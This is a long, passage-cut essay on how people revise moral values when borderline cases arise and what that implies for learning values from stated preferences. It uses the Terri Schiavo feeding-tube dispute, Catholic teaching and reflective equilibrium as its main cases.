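# How people revise moral values when they meet new borderline cases, and whether stated values are stable enough to learn from

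## The question and the distinctions it depends on

People who hold a moral value with confidence sometimes meet a case that the value does not clearly settle. Suppose someone who is certain that killing is wrong visits a patient who breathes on her own, and sleeps and wakes, but has lost most of her brain and shows no sign of awareness. Doctors call this lasting condition a persistent vegetative state. A tube feeds the patient, and she will die within a few weeks if the doctors withdraw it. The visitor is still certain that killing is wrong, but she cannot work out from that conviction whether withdrawing the tube would be killing, whether there is still someone there to kill, or what the doctors should do. People in her position tend to argue, and some come away with a different value or a more precise version of the old one. How that change happens is a question for philosophy and psychology.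 It also matters in practice, because doctors, pollsters and builders of AI systems ask people what they value and act on the answers later.

### Values, principles and verdicts

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something she wants only for what it leads to. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gives the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin because he expects it to cure her, and if he came to expect that it would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. He attaches no such condition to wanting her alive. A feeding tube is an instrumental value for practically everyone, but people disagree about whether the life it sustains is a terminal value. Robert P. George describes this disagreement in *Terri Schiavo*, about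 the Florida woman whose husband and parents went to court over her feeding tube. Some people hold that every human life has equal and inherent worth, whatever the person's infirmity, while others find that worth only in the life of a person and not in "mere biological human life". A brain scan alone will not change which of these views someone holds.

Philosophers often call terminal values "intrinsic", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* treats "in itself" and "for its own sake" as two ways of saying the same thing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss a reason to distinguish the two phrases: a thing might matter as an end because of its relations to other things, not because of its internal properties. For example, a son may want his mother's body to go on living because it is his mother's, and for no further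 purpose. His value is terminal even though it depends on the body's relation to him.

A verdict is a judgment about what is right in one particular case, such as "the doctors should leave this tube in". A principle is a general moral claim meant to cover many cases, such as "do not kill". Many philosophers hold that a principle always counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by another principle. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, traces this view to the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Jeff McMahan observes in the preface to *The Ethics of Killing* that virtually everybody recognizes exceptions to "do not kill", among them self-defense and some killing in war.

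An exception differs from a borderline case, which a concept or principle neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. A soldier who shoots an enemy has clearly killed someone, and the only dispute is whether he had a good enough reason. With the patient on the feeding tube, it is unclear whether the principle applies at all, since people can doubt both that withdrawing the tube is killing and that a person remains.

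### Three senses of "what she values"

A man tells a pollster that he would never stop his wife's feeding. Two years later, at the hospital, he signs the form that stops it. A year after that, having thought it over, he may stand by the signature or by what he told the pollster. His first answer gives his stated value, and his signature gives the value that his choice shows, which economists call a revealed preference. His reflective value is whatever he would endorse after thinking the matter through with the relevant facts in hand. (Philosophers call the end state of that thinking, once principles and verdicts fit each other, reflective equilibrium.)

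Stated and chosen values differ for fairly well-known reasons. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which borrows the contrast from the social sciences to study language models, what people say they prefer leans towards ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers, while their behavior shows what they prefer under real constraints. This doesn't make behavior the better guide. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that people prefer some things that harm them, that they adapt their preferences to their circumstances, and that choices are reliable evidence only about decisions people actually face. The last limit is especially serious here because few people ever decide about a feeding tube, so choices provide the least evidence in the cases where the old value no longer gives an answer. Even a recorded choice may not reflect a person's values,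 since the husband may have signed because he was exhausted.

Reflective values can be observed only through a particular piece of reflection, which may itself create the value. When asked for their reasons, two participants in the kidney allocation interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their opinion on whether a patient's dependents should matter. The question may have revealed something they already cared about, or they may have formed the view on the spot. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes a middle position, that people in a new context have latent values and turn them into concrete preferences by reflecting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly holds that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about a value rather than the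 value itself. If so, a person's preference can change while the underlying values, norms and reasons stay the same.

### Five explanations of one changed verdict

In a hypothetical study, a researcher gives Joan a questionnaire in March that includes the question of whether doctors should withdraw the feeding tube from a patient who has been in a persistent vegetative state for two years. The patient left no advance directive (a document in which a person says what treatment she wants if she can no longer decide), but her sister says she would have hated to live like this. Joan answers no, because she thinks that would be killing. In September the researcher asks again, and Joan answers yes.

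She may have a **new belief about the facts**. In March she thought such patients wake up quite often. Over the summer a neurologist told her how rarely that happens after two years. Her values haven't changed, but she has learned that the tube doesn't serve them.

The change may be **noise**, meaning that inattention, wording, question order or mood changed Joan's answer while her values stayed the same. Suppose the September form replaced the March form's "stop feeding her" with "allow her to die", and Joan filled it in late at night. Given the March form and a night's sleep, she would answer no again.

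The change may be **specification**. Joan still holds "do not kill", but she has made it more exact: to kill is to end the life of someone who has some awareness or could regain it. Furlan credits the philosopher Henry Richardson with naming this procedure. Richardson requires that whatever satisfies the new norm also satisfy the old one, and that the added clause not simply create an exception. Joan meets these conditions only if it really was open whether withdrawing the tube is killing. If the old principle plainly covered the case, she has made an exception to it. Furlan doubts that the idea is coherent at all, since Richardson wants the specified norm both to preserve the original and to modify its content. Borderline cases weaken this objection somewhat, because Joan can leave every clear case as it was and add an answer only where she had none. But someone who sides with George would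 say that the case was never open, and that she has given up the principle even though she still calls it "do not kill".

Joan's change may be **reweighting**. She cares about preserving life and about not forcing people into a condition they would have hated. She held both values in March and still does, but after a summer spent nursing her own mother, she gives the second more weight. On Ross's view, the outweighed consideration keeps its force, so Joan should still feel that there is a reason against her new answer.

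The change may instead be **replacement**, in which she loses a terminal value or gains a new one. In this case, she valued the life of a human body for its own sake in March but no longer does, so she has crossed George's line.

A yes or no answer alone does little to separate these stories, as a worked example shows. Yudkowsky uses the standard formula for an act's expected utility, which multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability given the act and adds the results. The utilities represent terminal values, and the probabilities represent beliefs about the facts. Suppose Joan assigns a utility of 0 to the patient's death and 1 to her recovery. She assigns −0.2 to life without awareness, made up of +0.3 for the continued life and −0.5 for imposing a state the patient would have hated. If Joan puts the chance of recovery at 0.3, keeping the tube has an expected utility of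 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = 0.16. This is above 0, so she answers no to withdrawal. If the neurologist convinces her that the chance is only 0.05, the expected utility falls to −0.14 and she answers yes. She could also change her answer while still putting the chance at 0.3. Reweighting could change the two components to +0.2 and −0.7, while replacement could remove the +0.3 altogether. Both changes lower the utility of life without awareness to −0.5 and the expected utility of keeping the tube to −0.05, so Joan again answers yes.

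Specification does not fit into the formula, which needs a utility for every outcome before it can be applied. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues similarly criticize most models of rational action for assuming that all possible states are defined in advance and that preferences change only when beliefs do. People also change their preferences when they discover a possibility they had not foreseen.

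To tell the explanations apart, the researcher has to ask Joan about something else.

| Explanation | A further question for Joan | An answer that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | What if this patient had a good chance of waking? | She goes back to "leave the tube in" |
| Noise | The March form again, on several days | Mostly her March answer |
| Specification | What if the patient had faint but real awareness? | "Then it would be killing" |
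| Reweighting | May a fully conscious patient refuse a ventilator? | A readier yes than in March |
| Replacement | Apart from any hope of recovery, is anything of value lost when she dies? | "No", where in March she said yes |

Two or three of the changes in the table can happen together, and one can cause another. If Joan visits a ward, she learns what these patients are like, and the visit may also change what she cares about. Even if her new belief came first, her change of verdict counts as a response to a new fact only if that belief, together with her old values, justifies the new verdict.

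### Why a learner needs to know which it was

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, usually so that a machine can act on it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods of training language models on people's preferences because these methods treat the preferences as static. A learner that assumes this has to treat Joan's two answers as two measurements of the same fixed preference.

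Averaging repeated answers is the right way to treat noise. If Joan gives her settled answer 80 percent of the time and her slips are independent, a single answer will mislead the learner one time in five, and the majority of five answers roughly one time in seventeen. But her slips are not independent if a slanted wording pushes every answer the same way, and repeating the question won't remove that bias unless the wording varies too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of the kind developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. They found that the raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgment on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.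 This shows that how noise is treated matters a good deal, but not that the new majorities were closer to what people value, because a rater can be inconsistent simply because the question is hard. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing people who have no view and answer anyway, whose responses a learner should exclude or count for less, from people who form a preference on the spot out of real considerations, whose responses carry a partial signal.

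If a new fact changed Joan's answer instead, the learner should leave its record of her values unchanged, pass the fact on to others who share her old belief, and revisit any of her other answers that rested on that belief. If it records that Joan has stopped caring about such patients, and someone later finds a treatment, it will advise against putting the tube back in when Joan wants it.

If Joan's value changed between March and September, averaging her answers is plainly wrong, because the midpoint may be a position she never held. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI system should then align with the earlier preference, the later one, neither or a mixture. They think the answer depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values, and they count change through exposure and reflection as legitimate. Specification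 is probably the easiest kind of change to follow, as long as the old value left the case open. Replacement is harder, because in March Joan would have objected to what she wants in September. A learner that cannot decide which preference to follow can at least detect the change and ask her before it acts.

### What each kind of evidence can detect

The best way to measure noise in people's moral judgments is to ask them the same questions repeatedly. In the two experiments of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants chose between hypothetical kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some scenarios came back in every session. Few people learn much about kidneys or change their terminal values in two weeks, so most reversals are likely to be noise, though the questions themselves may lead people to reconsider. Keswani and colleagues used a similar design.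 They measured response stability, which is how often a person gives her own most frequent answer, and also fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. In principle, this separates someone whose answers waver while the weights she gives to facts about the patients stay fixed from someone whose weights have changed, although a model fitted to 60 wavering answers will also vary somewhat between sessions. Some participants' later choices also fitted a simpler model that relied on fewer facts about the patients, which could mean that they had decided what matters or that they had lost interest.

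Repeated surveys of the same people over several years can detect lasting change, but they cannot distinguish a new fact from a new value unless they also include questions about beliefs. In experiments that present people with a conflicting case, the experimenter can hold the facts fixed and observe whether a participant changes the principle or the verdict. This makes it possible to observe specification and reweighting, but usually only within a single session. Clinical studies concern choices that patients actually face. A patient who changes her mind about life support after a serious illness may have learned what the illness is like, or may now weigh comfort and survival differently, and her answer alone does not show which. Court records and public argument, as in the Schiavo case, show which facts and values people appealed to, but seldom document one person's change from an old verdict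 to a new one. Tests of models trained on people's past choices can show that the old answers did not determine the new ones, but not why.

Replacement is the hardest of the five to establish. An investigator would have to rule out a new belief as the explanation for the change, show that the change lasted, and show that the new value is not just a more precise version of the old one. The first two require years of answers from the same people and a record of their beliefs. The third also requires a philosophical account of when a revised principle still serves the same purpose.

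## The Terri Schiavo case and what it asked people to decide

Almost everyone who argued about Terri Schiavo agreed that killing is wrong and that doctors should respect a patient's wishes, but they disagreed about whether either principle applied to her case. The dispute went through the courts for seven years and left an unusually full record of what each side relied on, so we can work out which evidence should have changed each side's mind.

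### From the collapse to the autopsy

Schiavo was 26 when her heart stopped at her home in St. Petersburg, Florida, on February 25, 1990. Paramedics revived her, but her brain had gone without oxygen for several minutes. She came out of a coma that spring without regaining awareness, and within about a year two doctors had independently diagnosed a persistent vegetative state. A court appointed her husband, Michael, her guardian, and her parents, Robert and Mary Schindler, did not object. He took her to California for an experimental brain stimulator, and therapists worked with her until 1994, but none of it helped. According to a University of Miami timeline, Michael and the Schindlers fell out in February 1993 over her therapy and, by his account, over money from a malpractice case. About $750,000 of that money had gone into a trust for her care.

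In May 1998 Michael Schiavo asked the court to authorize the removal of his wife's feeding tube. She had left no advance directive. Richard Pearse, whom the court appointed to look after her interests, agreed that she had no chance of improving but advised against removal, partly because her husband stood to inherit what was left in the trust. Judge George Greer held a trial in January 2000 and heard 18 witnesses. Michael Schiavo testified that in the mid-1980s, after the couple had watched a film about a patient on a ventilator, his wife had said she would not want life support. His brother and sister-in-law recalled similar remarks. Her parents said she would want to live. Greer believed the husband's witnesses and ruled for him. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2001), restating why it had upheld that ruling, cited "clear and convincing evidence" that she would have chosen in February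 2000 to stop the procedures prolonging her life.

Staff removed the tube three times. They first removed it on April 24, 2001, but two days later another judge ordered it put back while he considered the parents' claim that Michael Schiavo had lied about his wife's remarks. The appeal court then required a new medical hearing with five doctors. In October 2002 the two chosen by the parents testified that Terri Schiavo was minimally conscious, meaning she had slight but real awareness, while the other three testified that she was in a persistent vegetative state. The court also had six hours of video of her. Her parents and their supporters released less than six minutes of it, in clips they thought supported their case. Greer watched all six hours and concluded that she did not consistently respond to her mother. He ruled against the parents again, and staff removed the tube a second time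 on October 15, 2003. Within a week the Florida legislature passed "Terri's Law", which let Governor Jeb Bush order the tube put back. The Florida Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in September 2004.

Schiavo's feeding tube was removed for the third time on March 18, 2005. Early on March 21, the House of Representatives voted 203 to 58 for a bill that sent only her case to the federal courts, and President George W. Bush signed it at 1:11 a.m. A federal judge refused to order her feeding restored (Whittemore, 2005). Higher courts left his decision in place, and Schiavo died on March 31.

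The medical examiner, Jon Thogmartin, released the autopsy results in June. *Autopsy supports claim that Schiavo was in a persistent vegetative state* (Charatan, 2005) reports that Schiavo's brain weighed 615 grams, about half the expected weight for a woman of her age. Thogmartin called the damage irreversible and concluded that she could not have swallowed food. He found no evidence of abuse, and he could not establish why she had collapsed. Baptist News Global reported that the pathologists could not say for certain whether she had been in a vegetative or a minimally conscious state, because doctors diagnose both by examining living patients.

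### A body that breathes without awareness

The brainstem keeps a person breathing and helps drive the sleep-wake cycle. Awareness also depends on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is more vulnerable to a lack of oxygen. Paramedics can therefore restart a heart in time to save the brainstem but too late to save the cortex. Schiavo breathed without a machine, and her eyes opened. Without resuscitation she would have died in 1990, and without a feeding tube she would have died soon afterwards. Before resuscitation and feeding tubes were available, a person who permanently lost awareness soon stopped breathing too, so hardly anyone had to say whether "do not kill" is meant to protect awareness or breathing.

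The first new rules concerned a different kind of patient. By the 1960s a ventilator could keep someone breathing after their whole brain had stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed, in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, that doctors should declare such patients dead. The patient had to be unresponsive, without reflexes and unable to breathe without the machine. A flat recording of brain waves confirmed the diagnosis, and doctors had to repeat the tests a day later. This looks like specification, since the ventilator had made a heartbeat an unreliable sign of life. But the committee also gave practical reasons, including the burden on families and hospitals and the disputes over transplant organs that the old definition could cause. A critic could fairly suspect that it had adjusted the concept of death to permit what doctors already wanted to do.

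In either case, the new definition did not cover Schiavo, whose brainstem still worked. American law later required that the whole brain, including the brainstem, stop working before doctors declare death on neurological grounds. She was legally a living patient, and the question was whether anyone could stop her treatment.

Courts had answered that question in steps. Karen Ann Quinlan entered a persistent vegetative state in 1975, and the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that her right to privacy allowed her family to have her ventilator removed. She kept breathing without it and lived until 1985. Nancy Cruzan, who entered the same state in 1983, needed only a feeding tube. In 1990 the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require "clear and convincing evidence" that she would have wanted it removed. Her family produced more evidence later that year, and she died after her doctors withdrew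 the tube. Also in 1990, the Florida Supreme Court held that the right to refuse treatment covers all decisions about one's health, in a case about Estelle Browning, an elderly woman whose living will refused food and water through a tube. In 1997 Florida changed its law so that a judge could rely on reported conversations when a patient in a persistent vegetative state had left nothing in writing.

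The right to refuse treatment had spread from ventilators to feeding tubes, and from written instructions to remembered remarks. Each extension is defensible, but together they made the decision depend heavily on what Schiavo had said about a ventilator after watching a film. Her parents later argued that Florida law at the time of her remarks did not count tube feeding as a life-prolonging procedure, so she could hardly have meant to refuse it (Baptist Press, 2005). Greer rejected the argument, but her stated wish still left her own case open, much as "do not kill" did.

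### The arguments on each side

Michael Schiavo's legal case rested on Terri's wishes. An adult may refuse medical treatment even if she will die without it, and it would be strange if she lost that right on the day she could no longer speak. If she did, other people would decide for her according to their own values, however clearly she had expressed hers. The weak point in this argument is the evidence of what Terri wanted. She had stated a value about a different machine but had never made an actual choice, so Greer had to reconstruct what she would have endorsed. Snead, in *The (Surprising) Truth about Schiavo*, accepts that patients' wishes matter but argues that the Florida courts abandoned the standard of proof that was supposed to protect them. Critics also doubted Michael, the main witness. The Washington Examiner's *The Guardian* points out that he acknowledged two conflicts of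 interest when he petitioned the court: he would probably want to remarry, and he would inherit more than $700,000. But the appeal court said in 2003, after examining the evidence and watching the videos in full, that it would have reached the same decision as Greer if it had judged the case afresh.

Others thought her wishes could not settle the matter. George argues that it is arbitrary to make human dignity depend on mental abilities a person can use now. Newborn babies cannot reason or choose either, but in his view they have dignity because they belong to a kind of being with a rational nature, as Schiavo did. A critic will reply that a baby is on the way to reasoning, while Schiavo had permanently lost the means to do it. George doesn't think doctors must do everything possible to prolong every life. He distinguishes between aiming at death and accepting it as a side effect. A soldier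 who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades accepts death as a side effect, because he would still achieve his aim if he survived. George holds that withdrawing Schiavo's food and water was different because its purpose was her death.

Someone could answer that the purpose was to end a treatment she had refused, and that if she had lived on without the tube, that would not have defeated anyone's purpose. There is some support for both views in the court record. In February 2005 her parents asked for permission to try feeding her by mouth, and Greer refused, which seems to support George. But Greer refused because he considered it another experimental procedure, and she had already failed swallowing tests.

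Twelve disability groups, led by Not Dead Yet, filed a brief in 2003 against removing Schiavo's feeding tube. Their disability-rights objection does not depend on George's view of human nature. They argued that doctors often misdiagnose the vegetative state and that relatives who decide for a patient can have interests of their own. They feared that healthy people would judge a severely disabled life not worth living and act on that judgment for someone who had not consented. *The challenge of Terri Schiavo* makes a related complaint, that bioethicists treated the issues as settled and so missed why so many people reacted so strongly. The objection is strongest when there is little evidence of the patient's own wishes and weaker against a clear written refusal, although patients' wishes can change with illness.

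Another view was that Terri Schiavo had already died before the tube was removed. *Life, Death, and the Terri Schiavo Case* (2020), from NYU's Division of Medical Ethics, includes Michael Schiavo's remark that "Terri died 15 years ago". Her grave marker, which he had inscribed, gives the day she collapsed as the day she "Departed this Earth" and the day her body died as the day she was "At Peace". McMahan defends a philosophical version of this view in *The Ethics of Killing*, arguing that each of us is an embodied mind, so a person can cease to exist while her organism lives on. If that is right, removing the tube killed an organism but no person. Someone who holds this view can still appeal to her wishes, since people often carry out the wishes of the dead.

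President Bush argued that when people are unsure in such circumstances, "it is always wise to err on the side of life". *Erring on the side of life* (Merrell, 2009) explains the argument's appeal with the example of a hunter who sees something move in a bush that may be a deer or his friend. If he holds his fire and it was a deer, he can shoot later, but if he shoots his friend, he can never undo it. Likewise, doctors who leave a feeding tube in place can remove it later, but they can't reverse the death that follows its removal.

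Merrell objects that keeping the tube in place may also do something irreversible. If Schiavo had not wanted to live in this condition, every year of it wronged her, and removing the tube later would not give those years back, any more than a pardon gives an innocent prisoner back the years he lost. One possible reply is that she could not have noticed. Merrell, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, answers that slander harms people who never hear of it, and even people who have died.

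Because neither mistake can be undone, the choice depends on how likely and how bad each one is. Suppose a judge is 80 percent sure that Schiavo would have refused the tube. If he keeps it in, he has an 80 percent chance of wrongly prolonging her life. If he removes it, he has a 20 percent chance of wrongly ending it. Keeping the tube is then the better choice only if wrongly ending her life is more than four times as bad as wrongly prolonging it. Someone who believes this can still err on the side of life, but they have already taken a position on how bad death is, which was part of the dispute. Bush's argument is more persuasive as a reason for delay, because a few more months for another examination would add little to a wrong that had already lasted years.

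In *"Culture of Life" Politics at the Bedside*, the health lawyer George Annas (2005) proposed the opposite default, that decisions in doubtful cases should err on the side of liberty, meaning the patient's right to decide about treatment. But this default helps only if someone knows what the patient would have decided.

### Facts, wishes and values

People on both sides argued about all three, often at once. One way to separate them is to ask what new evidence should have changed each verdict.

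| Position | Evidence that should have changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Follow her wishes | Proof that she would have wanted the tube |
| Every human life has equal worth | Signs that feeding was harming her |
| Disability-rights objection | A clear refusal in her own words, covering tube feeding |
| The person had already died | Signs of awareness, or a real chance of regaining it |
| Err on the side of life | Near certainty about both her condition and her wishes |

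The case raised a question of fact about Terri Schiavo's medical condition, a question about her wishes, which depended on what she had said and meant, and a question of value about the worth of an unaware human life. The classroom unit from NYU Division of Medical Ethics adds the question of who should decide, which was the subject of much of the political argument.

The autopsy was close to a test of how much the facts mattered. It confirmed most of what the husband's doctors had said, but few prominent people changed their positions. George wrote that nothing in his analysis had changed, because the state of her brain was irrelevant to her status as a person. A White House spokesman said the results did not alter the president's view that the feeding tube should have stayed in, the Sun Journal reported. Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader and a physician, had questioned the diagnosis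 after watching about an hour of video, and he defended himself after the autopsy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Schiavo Was Beyond Saving, Autopsy Finds*, her parents' supporters took the finding that she had been in no danger of dying soon as proof that her death was unnecessary.

George's reaction is consistent, because he had never based his case on her prospects. It is harder to say what the dispute over facts had meant to her parents, who had argued for years that she was minimally conscious and would want to live. But Wolfson (2003), her new court-appointed guardian, wrote in *A Report to Governor Jeb Bush and the 6th Judicial Circuit* that the family had testified they would keep her alive "at any and all costs" (reproduced on the blog *same old played out scenes*, 2005). Read literally, this makes her continued life a terminal value for them. In that case, they would have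 argued about her awareness because a court could act on facts and wishes but not on their love for their daughter.

### A Catholic rule for feeding tubes

Catholic teaching on tube feeding shows how a tradition can make a principle more exact over several centuries. Catholics must take reasonable care of their lives, and sixteenth-century theologians asked how far that duty went. Francisco de Vitoria concluded that a sick person who could eat only with great effort did not sin by stopping. Such cases led theologians to distinguish ordinary means of preserving life, which a person must use, from extraordinary means, which a person may refuse because they are too burdensome or offer too little benefit. Pope Pius XII applied the distinction to ventilators in 1957.

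Catholics had not settled whether a feeding tube was ordinary care, and in the early 1990s the bishops of Texas and Pennsylvania published conflicting guidance. In March 2004, with the Schiavo case in the courts, Pope John Paul II told a congress on the vegetative state that giving food and water, even by artificial means, was natural care and not a medical act, and that it was "in principle" ordinary and obligatory. George reads "in principle" as "in most cases", which leaves room to withhold food that would itself harm the patient. American bishops asked the Vatican for clarification soon after Schiavo's death. The Vatican replied in 2007 that the duty held even when doctors were sure the patient would never regain consciousness, except where the body could not absorb the food or the feeding caused significant discomfort.

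The 2004 address counts as specification by Richardson's test if the old rule had left the case open. Some Catholics thought the rule had already answered it the other way. In February 2009 seven directors of bioethics programs at Jesuit universities questioned the papal teaching in the magazine *Commonweal*, and in June fourteen Catholic scholars defended it, according to the University of Miami. A critic could say that the pope had changed the principle, because the older distinction depended on what the treatment was like for the patient, while the new rule depended more on the nature of food. His defenders can reply that food and water had always been the clearest example of ordinary care and that a tube is only another way to deliver them.

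In 2024 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics, shifted the emphasis again in a short lexicon on the end of life. The academy noted that technicians prepare tube feeds in a laboratory and that doctors deliver them with medical devices, and it said that a doctor must respect an informed refusal, including one made in advance. It did not withdraw the 2007 reply, and the lexicon has less authority. But a Catholic who read only the lexicon might well judge a case like Schiavo's differently from one who read only the reply.

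The order of events also affected how her wishes were reconstructed. Schiavo was raised a Catholic, and in July 2004 her parents asked Greer to reconsider because of the pope's address. They argued that removing the tube would now violate her religious freedom and endanger her soul. Greer denied the motion that October. In February 2000 he had asked what she would have chosen, and her parents were in effect asking what she would have chosen after her church had explained its rule, an explanation she had never heard.

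### Awareness that doctors cannot see

Knowledge about patients in this condition has also changed since 2005. A patient who is aware but cannot move will fail every bedside test that depends on movement. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state while asking her to imagine playing tennis. Her brain showed activity in the same areas as healthy volunteers' brains, which suggested that she had understood and followed the instruction.

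In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien and colleagues gave similar instructions to a larger group of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands. Using brain scans, recordings of electrical activity in the brain, or both, they detected a response in 60 patients, or 25 percent. The tests probably missed others, since they detected a response in only 43 of another 112 patients who visibly followed commands. The 25 percent does not apply directly to people like Schiavo, because the sample included patients with some signs of consciousness, and hidden responses were more common after physical injuries to the head than after other kinds of damage. Schiavo's brain had lost so many cells that the findings give little reason to question her diagnosis.

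They do reopen verdicts that rested on the general belief that an unresponsive patient has no awareness. That belief supported the thought that nobody was there to protect, and also the thought that nobody was there to suffer. Someone who learns that a patient may be aware can no longer assume either, and may conclude that removing the tube kills a person or that keeping it in traps a person in a state worse than death. Two people who agreed in 2005 could disagree after learning the same new fact, without either having changed their values. If a scanner allowed some patients to answer questions, doctors might be able to ask them what they want.

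### Polls and changes of mind

The wording of the 2005 polls about Schiavo affects what they show. ABC News, in a poll published on March 21, first told people that she had brain damage and had been on life support for 15 years. It added, "Doctors say she has no consciousness and her condition is irreversible." Sixty-three percent then supported removing the tube. Gallup, which polled between March 18 and 20, supplied no diagnosis. It asked whether the tube should have been removed "based on what you have heard or read about the case", and 56 percent said yes and 31 percent said no. The facts ABC supplied may explain its higher figure, but the two questions differ in too many other ways to be sure.

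Gallup asked the same question again on April 1 and 2, just after she died. Support for removal had fallen to 53 percent and opposition had risen to 41 percent. Much of the new opposition could have come from people forming a view for the first time, since the share with no opinion had fallen from 13 percent to 6. Others may have changed their minds because of her death, temporarily or permanently. Polls of this kind measure totals and don't track individuals, so even a large shift would not show who had changed their answer or why.

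Large majorities opposed federal involvement in the case. In the ABC poll, 70 percent opposed the law that sent it to the federal courts, and a CBS News poll found that 82 percent wanted Congress and the president to stay out. This opposition may have influenced what politicians said later. Mel Martinez, a Florida senator who had backed the law, said in February 2006, "Perhaps this was not in the realm of federal concern." The timeline from the University of Miami also records that Barack Obama, in a debate in February 2008, named the Senate's agreement to the law as the decision he would take back. He said he had been uncomfortable at the time and that "as a constitutional law professor, I knew better".

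Martinez's change seems most like reweighting, in which he came to give the authority of state courts more weight against the wish to save Schiavo. Or he may have learned only that the law was unpopular, which would be a new fact about voters. Obama's statement does not fit any of the five explanations well, because by his own account he held the same view in 2005 and failed to act on it. Neither man said he had changed his mind about whether her life had value or whether removing the tube was killing.

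Two other changes bear more directly on how people revise their values. Michael Schiavo spent the first years after the collapse seeking treatments for his wife, and in 1993 he asked doctors not to resuscitate her if her heart stopped again. The obvious explanation is that his beliefs about the facts changed, since repeated treatments had failed. His critics attributed the change to the malpractice money, which had arrived only months earlier, so the timing fits both explanations. George mentions a smaller change in his own thinking. He had "come to think" that the difference between killing and letting die, properly understood, is not always morally meaningless. This is a revised principle in his own words, most likely a specification, and it did not change his verdict on Schiavo.

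None of these people reported giving up a terminal value or gaining one, though some of the millions who followed the case may have done so without leaving a record. People who shared the principle "do not kill" gave opposite answers, and most kept those answers after the autopsy, so the principle left a question open. A single dispute, however well documented, cannot show how often a case like this changes what an individual values for its own sake.

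## Philosophical accounts of how a hard case changes a principle

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed that people should amend a rule of logic if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied this mutual correction of rules and cases to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the end state reflective equilibrium. Most philosophical discussion of how a case changes a principle now starts with this idea, though it leaves open whether someone who revises "do not kill" has changed her value or only understood it better.

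### Narrow and wide equilibrium

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted the process to use only judgments that a person makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer, and he thought she could discard any that she makes with hesitation. People usually hesitate over borderline cases, so under this rule a person has to take her principle from the cases where she is confident and then extend it to the doubtful one. DeGrazia and Millum, in *Methodology*, a chapter on method in bioethics, think this is right, because a theory that never guided a doubtful judgment would be an academic exercise. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that although a hesitant judgment may well be rejected in the end, this is no reason to exclude it at the start.

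A case can still correct a principle if it reveals a firm verdict the person did not know she held. DeGrazia and Millum compare a doctor who could give a patient in terrible pain a lethal injection with a doctor who could withdraw life support from a similar patient. Someone who condemns the injection but accepts the withdrawal may discover that she already distinguishes killing from letting die. If she held that doctors must never hasten death, she must give up that principle, stop accepting the withdrawal, or show that the two don't conflict.

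In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit her initial judgments and makes only small corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred and Norman Daniels developed, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology or personal identity. She may abandon some of her initial convictions as a result. For a patient like Terri Schiavo, one relevant background theory is McMahan's view that each of us is an embodied mind, which supports a narrower reading of "do not kill".

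Daniels added that a background theory supports a principle only if it rests on something other than the verdicts the principle was meant to explain. A man who wants the tube removed may believe that a person ceases to exist when awareness ends. That belief adds nothing to his case if he holds it only because he already wants the tube removed, but it does if he holds it because of his views on memory, brain injury and survival in general.

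### A formal model

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too vague to test. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) answered with a model that a computer can run. They represent a topic as a fixed pool of sentences, their negations, and the valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

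Three scores measure how well she is doing. In the formulas, N is the number of sentences in the pool, leaving out the negations.

- Account = 1 − (D/N)². D rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory settles and she has taken no view on.
- Systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content.
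- Faithfulness = 1 − (L/N)², where L is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The total is a weighted sum, Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness, with weights that add up to 1. The person first picks the theory that gives the highest total for her current commitments. She then picks the commitments that give the highest total for that theory, and alternates between the two steps until neither changes anything. The process always stops because she switches only when the total rises, so she never returns to an earlier position, and a finite pool allows only finitely many positions.

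Here is an invented illustration. Ruth, a hospital chaplain, starts with four commitments:

- K: Doctors may never do anything that they know will end a patient's life.
- L: Doctors may not give a dying patient a lethal injection.
- V: Doctors may switch off a ventilator when a conscious patient asks them to.
- T: Doctors may withdraw the feeding tube from a permanently unaware patient who would have refused it.

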